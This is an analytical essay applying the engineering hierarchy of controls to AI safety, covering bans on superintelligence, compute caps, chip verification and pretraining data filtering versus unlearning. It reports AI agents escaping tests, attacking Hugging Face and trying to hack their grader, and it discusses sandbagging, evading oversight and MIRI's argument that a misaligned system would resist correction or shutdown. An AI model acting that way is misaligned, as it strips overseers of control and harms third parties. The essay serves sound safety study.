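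Varshney counted two measures as inherently safe. The first was to require interpretable models, so that people can find and remove the quirks. The second was to exclude features (the facts a model takes into account) that do not cause the outcome. Varshney sorted other measures into safety margins, designs that "fail safe" by passing uncertain cases to a person, and procedural safeguards such as audits and warnings.

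By the three tests, only excluding features deserves the top place. A feature the model never receives cannot distort its output, whereas an interpretable model keeps its quirks until someone notices and removes them. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) does not extend the label of inherently safe design to explanations produced afterwards for a complex model, because such an explanation is not the rule the model uses. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) applied the scheme to self-driving cars, judged inherently safe AI to be far off, and concentrated on error detectors and safety margins. The scheme is now mainly of historical interest for general AI, because a language model learns from enormous amounts of text and its developers have no list of features from which to remove those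 that are not causes.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) deals with current systems. It starts from the three steps in Guide 51 and orders AI measures by the part of the system they act on. Filtering the training data comes first because it intervenes earliest and resembles inherently safe design. Measures that change the model, such as fine-tuning and unlearning, come next, followed by monitors and filters in the system around the model. Measures in what the paper calls the ecosystem come last, and these include documentation and giving governments and other organisations the means to defend themselves.

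They then doubt whether anyone can rank AI measures by effectiveness in advance. There is evidence that filtering can robustly prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but it seems to work less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language, so a measure's effectiveness can depend on the hazard. Unlearning, which is further down their list, suppresses harmful abilities in most situations, but hostile users can easily restore them with clever prompts or more fine-tuning.

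These doubts are a good reason not to treat a measure's level as proof that it works, but a developer can still use the ordering to decide what to try first. Part of the difficulty also comes from ranking measures by where they act, which is not the same as how they protect. Fine-tuning would rank above withholding a bank connection because fine-tuning acts on the model and withholding the connection acts on the system around it. Yet a user with a clever prompt may get past the fine-tuning, while an agent without the connection cannot send money through it, whatever the prompt.

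Feakins and colleagues write about safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. They put elimination first but say it may not always be possible, particularly because developing the most advanced models is so complex. Their example is a model that has learned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its pretraining data. They think developers cannot fully design this knowledge out because there is so much data. The developer therefore turns to alignment training, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records the residual risk. Someone responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept it.

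The claim about the data is an assumption in a worked example, and it concerns only complete removal, so a developer might still greatly reduce the ability. Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive about timing. They object that most safety cases for AI are based on tests of a finished model, whereas aerospace engineers also rely on the decisions they made throughout development. A developer that waits until the model is finished to think about safety has missed the time when the upper levels of the ordering are easiest to use.

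Most catalogues of AI safety measures do not rank them, so they help an assessor find measures but not decide which to try first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists its examples of risk management practices alphabetically and recommends using several layers of protection. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), from a project at MIT, collects 831 measures from 13 documents and sorts them into four categories by type of activity. One category, technical and security controls, includes both alignment and protecting model weights from theft.

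*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes closer to the chemical engineers' thinking by discussing "safer design patterns" for advanced AI. It warns that these patterns are not enough on their own and can make a system perform worse. For example, agents built to explain their reasoning in a form people can read might be slower. By the three tests, this design is not inherently safer, because the explanation protects nobody until a person or program reads it and responds.

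### Hazards that adapt and people who seek them out

An advanced AI system might search for weaknesses in its controls, unlike chlorine, which can escape through a corroded valve but does not look for one. The European Commission's list of capabilities includes evading human oversight and recognising when someone is testing the model. The code also tells evaluators to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. *The Loss of Control Playbook* adds that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more tools.

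This matters most for layered safeguards. Engineers often estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying the chances that each component will fail. Kroll and colleagues criticise this practice even for ordinary technology, because it can give a false sense of control. The practice is even harder to justify when the system behind the safeguards can look for conditions in which they all fail at once.

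People may also want to reach the hazard. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The chemical industry has to deal with thieves too, but stolen model weights can be copied without limit, unlike a stolen drum of chemicals, which will run out.

Deliberate misuse is one of the main ways a dangerous AI ability could cause harm, so treating security as separate from safety suits AI badly. Engineers have often made that separation, as Mohseni and colleagues did with attackers on self-driving cars. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) suits AI better because it allows assessors to count threats as a type of hazard.

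The three tests still work, but an assessor has to apply them with an opponent in mind. A filter that misses one dangerous request in a million from ordinary users may miss every request from someone who has found the right wording. This favours measures near the top of the ordering, since nobody can get a model to use an ability it lacks. But an opponent may be able to restore the ability, so the test of whether a measure can be undone matters more for AI than for a chemical plant.

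### A provisional placement

The table's placements apply when the developer runs the model on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, users can remove the filters, and many of the other placements fall too. "Disputed" means that researchers disagree about the entry or that its level depends on how the assessor describes the hazard. The placements also ignore side effects, although Gipiškis and colleagues point out that a safety measure can itself create risk. For example, if a developer stores users' conversations to monitor them, those conversations could be stolen.

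| Measure | Hazard | Provisional level | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not building the system | All the hazards of that system | Elimination | No, though another developer may build one |
| Using a narrow model for the same job | Dangerous abilities the job does not need | Substitution | No, if it really does the job |
| Removing dangerous texts from pretraining data | Dangerous ability | Minimisation, beside substitution | Yes: some knowledge may remain, and tools or further training can restore it |
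| Withholding tools the task does not need | Access to tools | Elimination of that access | Yes: an operator may be able to grant it later with one click |
| Unlearning | Dangerous ability | Engineering control | Yes: its designers aim to remove the ability, but attackers can often recover it |
| Alignment training | Harmful goal or dangerous ability | Unsettled | Yes: it may change a goal but only restrain an ability |
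| Securing the servers that hold the weights | Copies of the weights | Engineering control, passive and active | No |
| Filtering requests and answers | Dangerous ability | Engineering control, active | No |
| Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions | Power to act | Administrative control | Yes: software can enforce the pause, but the person still has to judge well |
| Usage policy | Dangerous ability | Administrative control | No |
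| Giving likely victims defences, such as software patches | Dangerous ability | Personal protective equipment | Yes: a patch also removes a weakness, which protective clothing does not |

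## Elimination: not building or not releasing general AI

Not building a system is the only measure in the table above that removes all of that system's hazards. But companies and campaigners use "holding back" to mean any of four decisions, and each removes something different.

| Decision | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Never building systems beyond some level | Every hazard of those systems, including theft, since there are no weights to steal | Weaker systems, and the chips and know-how to build stronger ones |
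| Pausing | The hazards of the next system, until work resumes | Every existing system, and the next one afterwards |
| Building a system but not releasing it | Misuse by the public, and copies in outsiders' hands | The system's abilities and goals, theft, misuse by staff, and accidents inside the company |
| Declining one use | That developer's contribution to that use | The same system in every other use, and other developers' systems in that one |

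Elimination in NIOSH's sense requires never building the system. A ban is much easier to carry out before the system exists, because afterwards it requires finding and deleting every copy of the weights.

A pause eliminates the next system's hazards only while it lasts, so any lasting benefit depends on what developers improve during that time. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. During the delay, the new model cannot be stolen because it does not yet exist.

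Of the forms of elimination, declining a single use removes the least hazard. Early in 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics note that its agreement leaves broad room for military use. Anthropic kept its own models out of the work, but the people that work might endanger are safer only if OpenAI's terms prove as strict.

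### Models that companies build and hold back

A company's staff may use a model every day even if the company never sells it and it looks eliminated from the outside. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" and said it had no plans to release it externally. Staff were using it and another model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

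A model can also do damage before it has any customers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes during internal testing.

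By the three tests, withholding a model is partly an engineering control (the locked servers) and partly an administrative one (the decision to keep them locked). That decision can change quickly. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly, at first limiting only the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

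The advantage of withholding a model's weights is that the company can still publish them later, whereas it can't recall them after publishing them.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026 many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use or to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits the incidents the companies have disclosed.

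An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses its own models. This is correct, and it is an argument against internal-only use as a safety measure. A company that keeps a model for its own staff still has a system that might escape from a test, and it may be using that system to build the next one. Some insiders would let outsiders use products built with the strongest models but not the models themselves. That would stop strangers from prompting the models directly, but a few companies would still control the most capable systems.

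### The case for never building it

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives a detailed plan for stopping before such systems exist. He argues that nobody can control a system they can neither understand nor predict, and that even an obedient one would concentrate power and help people make weapons. He wants the limit to apply before anyone builds the system because, once it exists, its owner will be under enormous pressure to use it and others will be tempted to steal it. Astra's short delay is a mild example of that pressure.

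The plan would bar systems that combine three properties at or above the level of the most capable humans: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing the tasks well). A system with only two of them would be legal but need careful management. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a program that answers hard questions on any subject may be general and intelligent but not autonomous.

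Aguirre would enforce this partly through limits on computing. No more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations could go into any output of a model, including those used to train it, and no model could run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. A system running at that speed would reach the first limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. Aguirre estimates that the speed limit corresponds to around 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. No developer had trained a system with 10²⁷ operations when Aguirre wrote in March 2025. Developers would have to report their computing once it reached 1% of either limit.

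These caps are meant to rule out superintelligence, which usually means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They might still allow weaker systems that have all three properties, and experts disagree about where the threshold for such systems lies. Aguirre therefore adds rules that would make the developer of such a system liable for any harm it caused, even without proof of carelessness. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could pursue any of the companies responsible and leave them to divide the damages among themselves. In some cases executives would face criminal charges. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A judge could also halt work that endangered the public.

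Only the caps count as elimination. Liability makes a dangerous system expensive to build but leaves the choice to the company, and it can't deter a disaster that would leave no one alive to sue. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for the largest risks and wants licensing to follow, with safety guarantees required before top-tier systems are developed.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, published a much shorter demand for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety counts five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time among the signatories, along with political figures from the left and the right. The statement's page shows 71,390 signatures. The blogger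 thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64% of people agreed and 5% preferred the status quo.

A ban has broad support, but that doesn't show it would work. The statement leaves open who would judge the consensus and how to enforce the prohibition. Its main effect is to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that superintelligence is safe before building it.

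Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and reviewed its essay *The Problem*, which reaches the same conclusion. The essay argues that a system can solve hard problems over long periods only if it keeps pursuing an outcome despite obstacles. The essay adds that current training shapes a system's behaviour, but developers have no way to install a particular goal or check that it is there. A system with the wrong goal would treat anyone trying to correct it or switch it off as an obstacle. Developers couldn't safely test for this, because a system may behave quite differently once it has a real chance of seizing power.

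MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. It wants governments to set up an "off switch" and later ban superintelligence worldwide. For the off switch, governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance how to order a shutdown. The 90% estimate is one organisation's judgement, and much of it depends on the claim that training cannot give a system reliable goals, which many AI developers dispute. The point about testing is harder to answer, because it would apply even to a developer whose training had worked.

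Supporters of a ban can't claim Kletz as an ally, because he did not want to ban plants with large stocks of hazardous material. He was sure that where a large stock was essential, good design and operation could keep it under control. Aguirre and MIRI deny that superintelligence can be controlled in this way. Amodei (2026) is closer to Kletz. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he believes that companies can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The two sides disagree mainly about whether control is possible, which the hierarchy of controls cannot settle.

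### When the hazard is also the point

Hendershot's point about gasoline also applies to general AI, since designers may be unable to remove the hazard without losing what makes the product useful. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that unreleased models were also responsible for the Hugging Face attack. MIRI agrees that the machinery that could make a superintelligence dangerous "is the same machinery that makes it work at all". A superintelligence buried underground with no network connection might be harmless, but nobody would have a reason to build it.

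Aguirre answers that people want the results, and can often get them another way. A refinery can't make gasoline that doesn't burn, but a commuter wants to get to work and might take an electric train. Similarly, a hospital wants treatments and may not need a general AI to find them. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into the language model GPT-4. How far such tools can replace general systems is a question of substitution. Aguirre admits that the three properties are hard to separate, since greatly increasing one tends to increase the others.

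The gasoline argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone can build a general AI that is both powerful and free of hazard. It is a weaker reason to reject elimination, because people do give up useful things that are too dangerous. It does imply that elimination would mean giving up large benefits.

### When other developers keep building

If a chemical plant stops storing methyl isocyanate, its neighbours are safer whatever its competitors do, because a leak elsewhere won't reach them. But if one AI company stops building, a rival's system could still harm the same people. MIRI concedes that cautious projects may halt voluntarily, but that this does nothing to stop incautious ones. Fortune (2026) reported an insider's account that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian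 states build powerful AI first.

This is an argument against one company stopping alone, which neither Aguirre nor MIRI relies on. Both want an international agreement, which Aguirre thinks must include at least the United States and China. As some precedent for states choosing not to build what they could, Aguirre points out that no army has created cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though this is probably possible. But armies haven't much wanted such soldiers. Aguirre grants that the record of restraint is poor when a major power strongly wants a technology, and governments plainly want advanced AI.

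A company that stops alone may also achieve more than the objection implies. Amodei acknowledges that a company at the front of the field accelerates everyone else, so its departure would presumably slow the others down. Amodei's reason for staying is that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, for instance because they compete for the same recruits. That may be true of Anthropic, but every developer can tell itself that a less careful rival would take its place, and none of them will stop if they all act on that belief.

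Some AI leaders now offer to slow down if others do. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September 2026 that the company was open to slowing alongside other leading labs. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the industry has a shared set of safety standards. A company can act on such an offer only if it can tell whether its rivals have slowed down too.

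### Checking that nobody is building

A ban is only an administrative control if nobody can check whether developers are complying. Software is hard to inspect because people can copy it freely and change it instantly. Aguirre proposes inspecting chips instead, which are scarce and hard to make. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips, so a few firms could do much of the enforcement.

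Chips could have built-in mechanisms to help enforce the ban. One would let a chip connect only to other chips on an approved list, limiting the size of clusters. Another would shut a chip down unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. A third would help locate a chip by timing its replies to signed messages. Light travels about 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time can be at most 150 km from the sender. These mechanisms would turn part of the ban into an engineering control, though someone would still have to prevent tampering.

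Computing power is only a proxy for what a system can do, however, and the proxy gets worse with time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI improved at that rate, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁷ operations what now takes almost 10²⁹. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, which would require them to find ever smaller clusters.

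*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki has suggested limits that use perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means a better model. Because a limit on perplexity would apply to the model itself, more efficient training would not loosen it. But it would miss much of what a model learns after pretraining, when developers train it by trial and error and reward it for succeeding at tasks. Mills describes this kind of training as one driver of recent progress.

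Amodei puts more weight on embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same sort of access as employees who can watch a model during training. They could detect a broken promise that a chip count would miss. But they can only watch companies that let them in, so finding a secret project would still depend on tracking the hardware.

### The cost of going without

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A ban that delayed such cures would cause deaths, much as an accident does, although nobody could name the victims. Aguirre calls slower cures "a real cost".

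Aguirre offers two replies. The first is that doctors and scientists with powerful tools could achieve most of the same things, only more slowly. The second is that waiting, unlike disaster, is reversible, since people can build superintelligence once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. The second reply depends on the wait being short, but MIRI thinks the research could easily take several generations. In that case, most people alive today would miss any benefit that only superintelligence could bring.

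How much that matters depends on how likely a disaster is. If MIRI's estimate of 90% is right, almost any delay is worth it, but if the chance is one in 100,000, a 50-year delay would be very hard to justify. That likelihood is hard to estimate. EPA had a milder form of this problem when it analyzed chemical plants, because past accidents are a poor guide to a rare catastrophe, and superintelligence has no past accidents to draw on.

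Stopping too early could also limit what researchers learn about safety. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models can do both, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI replies that nobody can predict which system will be the first that people can't control. Developers who wait for the most informative moment may recognise it too late.

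### Limits on the table in late 2026

President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the end of September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), all of which are administrative measures.

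OpenAI moved closer to elimination on 30 November, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence can get, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They also argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, which is close to Aguirre's view.

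But Altman and Brockman expect the ceiling to rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, and they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their plan is therefore a series of pauses, each ending when the safeguards are ready. It would permanently eliminate a level of ability only if the safeguards for that level were never ready and every company still kept to the agreement.

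On the same day, Amodei rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law to slow it down. Part of the law would limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait gives staff time to test the new model, but by then the model exists and its weights are on the company's servers.

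## Minimisation: keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

A developer that builds a general model can still try to leave the most dangerous knowledge out of it. Pretraining data filtering, which removes text on dangerous subjects before training, is the closest AI counterpart to Kletz's "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak".

### Sorting the text

A pretraining collection can contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for experts to read. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the dangerous ones that takes less work. Its example is biology that could help someone make a weapon.

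1. A keyword list does the first sorting. The researchers had a language model pick out telltale terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. A program then searched the whole collection for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to need a closer look and went straight into the training set.
2. A classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the rest. It gives each document a probability of being dangerous, and can pass a harmless biology text that happens to use the listed words.
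3. A threshold settles the matter. The developer chooses a cut-off and drops every document that scores above it.

The classifier used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, mainly because the keyword list meant that most of the text didn't have to go through the classifier.

Lowering the filter's threshold removes more dangerous text but also more ordinary biology. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering too aggressively did the most damage to harmless chemistry and biology.

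Chen and colleagues also found that an accurate classifier does not always make a good filter. The most accurate method on their sample documents was a large model working from a written definition of harmful content. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they tried it as a second check on a cheaper classifier. A model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the sample documents, which an AI had written, were too unlike real web pages. A developer therefore has to judge a filter by training a model on the data it lets through, which is slow and expensive.

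### What the filtered models did not know

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch that differed only in their training text and in the safeguards added afterwards. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their strong filter dropped every document that the keyword list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase rich in scientific text. A weaker filter used the classifier in that final phase and dropped only 4.96%, so the classifier rated nearly half of what the keywords caught as harmless.

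The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions that are close to weapons research but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so a model could do well without knowing any biology. Before using the test, the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version that never shows the options side by side.

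The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. They scored above chance on the repaired multiple-choice questions, but below the unfiltered model. They showed no loss in unrelated abilities such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

Filtering had a smaller effect at Anthropic. It cut the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss elsewhere. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's score above chance. But the unfiltered model's score was already close to chance, so filtering could not lower it much.

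### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a sentence or two is dangerous, and it misses short dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents. Models can learn from such short passages, as OpenAI's early model GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology and everything else.

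Their classifier reads text in both directions, because "virus" can be a medical or a computing term depending on the words around it. They tried two ways of handling the tokens it flagged. In one, the model could read the medical words as context but did not learn to predict them. In the other, they replaced the words with a blank marker, so the model never saw them. The second worked better, and for the largest model it produced what Rathi and Radford call a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. Filtering whole documents produced about a 30-fold slowdown.

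To calculate a slowdown, they trained ordinary models of several sizes and plotted how well each one predicted medical text against the computing used to train it. They then found where a filtered model's performance fell on that curve. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model would with one 7,000th of the computing.

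An attacker could restore the ability by training the model directly on medical text, which takes far less computing than repeating pretraining, so the figure does not mean that an attack needs 7,000 times as much computing. The ratio is large partly because prediction improves slowly as computing grows, so a moderate gap in prediction corresponds to an enormous gap in computing. It also seems to lie outside the tested range, since the computing used to train the models varied only by a factor of hundreds. A safer reading than the exact ratio is that the method is much more effective than document filtering.

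Other tests gave similar results. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams, and one model's output wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores in other sciences were largely unaffected, although biology scores fell slightly.

Keeping a subject out of a model's training data can make it easier to teach the model to refuse questions about it. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the one that had never seen the medical words refused them about twice as often as the ordinary model, without refusing more of the other questions. Apparently it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The model trained with document filtering, however, refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

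### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to teach it the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their own models for 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of the biology they had filtered out. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. By the researchers' measure, filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after pretraining.

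Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of 10,000 steps takes close to ten hours on a single advanced chip and costs about $50. They count such a run as enough to restore what the filter had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is a weak barrier, because anyone who can run 100 training steps can run thousands. They think getting the text is harder. The documents they used are fairly harmless and came from the WMDP project, which cost more than $200,000. An attacker would need expertise to assemble a dangerous equivalent, and may have wanted the model because they lacked that expertise. But if one person assembles such a collection and posts it online, this barrier disappears for everyone else.

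The barrier is already gone for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins. Biologists use such models to predict, for instance, how a mutation will change a protein's function. Researchers worry that these predictions could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

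Filtering did the most damage to the largest models. The ordinary models' predictions about viral mutations improved by 0.196 between the smallest size and the largest, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The filtered models improved by only 0.071, although they kept pace with the ordinary models on other proteins. Most of the damage was to predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, for $47 to $79 in the case of the largest model.

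How easily someone could undo a filter therefore depends on the model. If the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers cannot fine-tune them, filtering counts as minimisation. If the weights and the missing text are both public, the filter is more like a removable guard, because anyone with $80 and some skill can undo it. An open-weight model falls between these cases for as long as the missing text stays scarce.

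### Why unlearning gives way sooner

Unlearning is meant to remove an ability from a model that already has it. One well-known method, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that dangerous text produces random activity inside it, while its handling of other text stays much the same. Circuit breaking also scrambles the activity that dangerous text would normally produce. O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering and found that it hid the dangerous knowledge better on their multiple-choice questions.

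The researchers fine-tuned both the filtered models and those with circuit breaking on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. The filtered models still knew no more about the subject, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Since the articles had taught the filtered models nothing about weapons, the other models must have had the knowledge all along.

This is probably because pretraining spreads knowledge of a subject across many weights and mixes it with related subjects, and nobody knows exactly which weights to change. A short round of fine-tuning can meet its target more easily by training the model to keep the knowledge out of its answers than by erasing it. More fine-tuning, even on unrelated text, can then undo that training. A model trained on filtered data has no hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

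The size of the advantage is uncertain. Rathi and Radford retrained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until each matched an ordinary model. The table shows how much text this took compared with RMU.

| Measure | Retraining text needed (RMU = 1) |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Filtering documents | 1.5 |
| Filtering tokens: the model reads the words but does not learn to predict them | 3 |
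| Filtering tokens: a blank marker replaces the words | 13 |

In this experiment, document filtering was only slightly harder to undo than unlearning, whereas *Deep Ignorance* found a tenfold advantage for filtering. The two studies differed in subject, unlearning method and model size.

Newer methods try to make an ability harder to relearn. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) briefly trains a model on the forbidden subject to find which internal units respond. It then pushes those units into a state in which further training barely changes them. Relearning is the right weakness to target, but an attacker who has the weights can look for other units to train.

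### Deleting part of the model

Gradient routing lets a model train on everything but controls where the model stores what it learns. After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which gives the adjustment for each weight. Normally every batch adjusts the whole network. With gradient routing, the adjustments from dangerous text go to a part of the network that the developer has set aside and can delete later.

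In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), dangerous text adjusts only a set-aside group of weights, which the developer permanently sets to zero at the end of training. The rest of the model has to work without those weights, so the training program also temporarily sets them to zero whenever the model reads ordinary text.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave an 800-million-parameter model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Switching a module off had much the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, so one training run could replace five separate runs, one for each version of the model they wanted to offer. When only some of the dangerous text was labelled, their method removed the subject far better than filtering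 did, which matters because no classifier finds everything.

Switching off a module also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, and much better than unlearning. But Roland and colleagues retrained on only about half a million tokens, compared with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect an attacker with much more text or computing power to recover some of the ability.

The level of this measure in the hierarchy of controls depends on what the developer does with the module. Deleting it before release is minimisation, like filtering. But the measure appeals to developers mainly because they can keep the module and switch it on for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The dangerous knowledge is then still on the server, behind a switch and a check on who is asking, and a thief who copies all the weights gets the module too.

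Developers also want to remove dangerous knowledge from models they have already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) works on a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The method teaches the dangerous subject to a few removable experts and trains the others to work without them, so that the others' own knowledge of the subject fades. This is partly a form of unlearning, so the faded knowledge might come back as easily as it does after other unlearning.

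### What filtering leaves in place

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read each summary first. Circuit breaking made models fail even when they had the summary, so the two measures complement each other, but no combination of them held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the same open-book test.

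The researchers add that a model with a search tool may offer little extra help, because a person who can search for the papers could also read them. This argument is reasonable for a single fact, but less reassuring when the user couldn't understand the papers or when an agent could read hundreds of them and combine what it found.

Filtering also works poorly against traits such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Two earlier groups removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, and some of their models became easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues tested several models from one of those projects and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to retrain. They suggest this is because such traits require no special knowledge, whereas scientific facts are precise and come from few documents. If they are right, filtering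 can reduce a model's dangerous abilities but does little about harmful goals.

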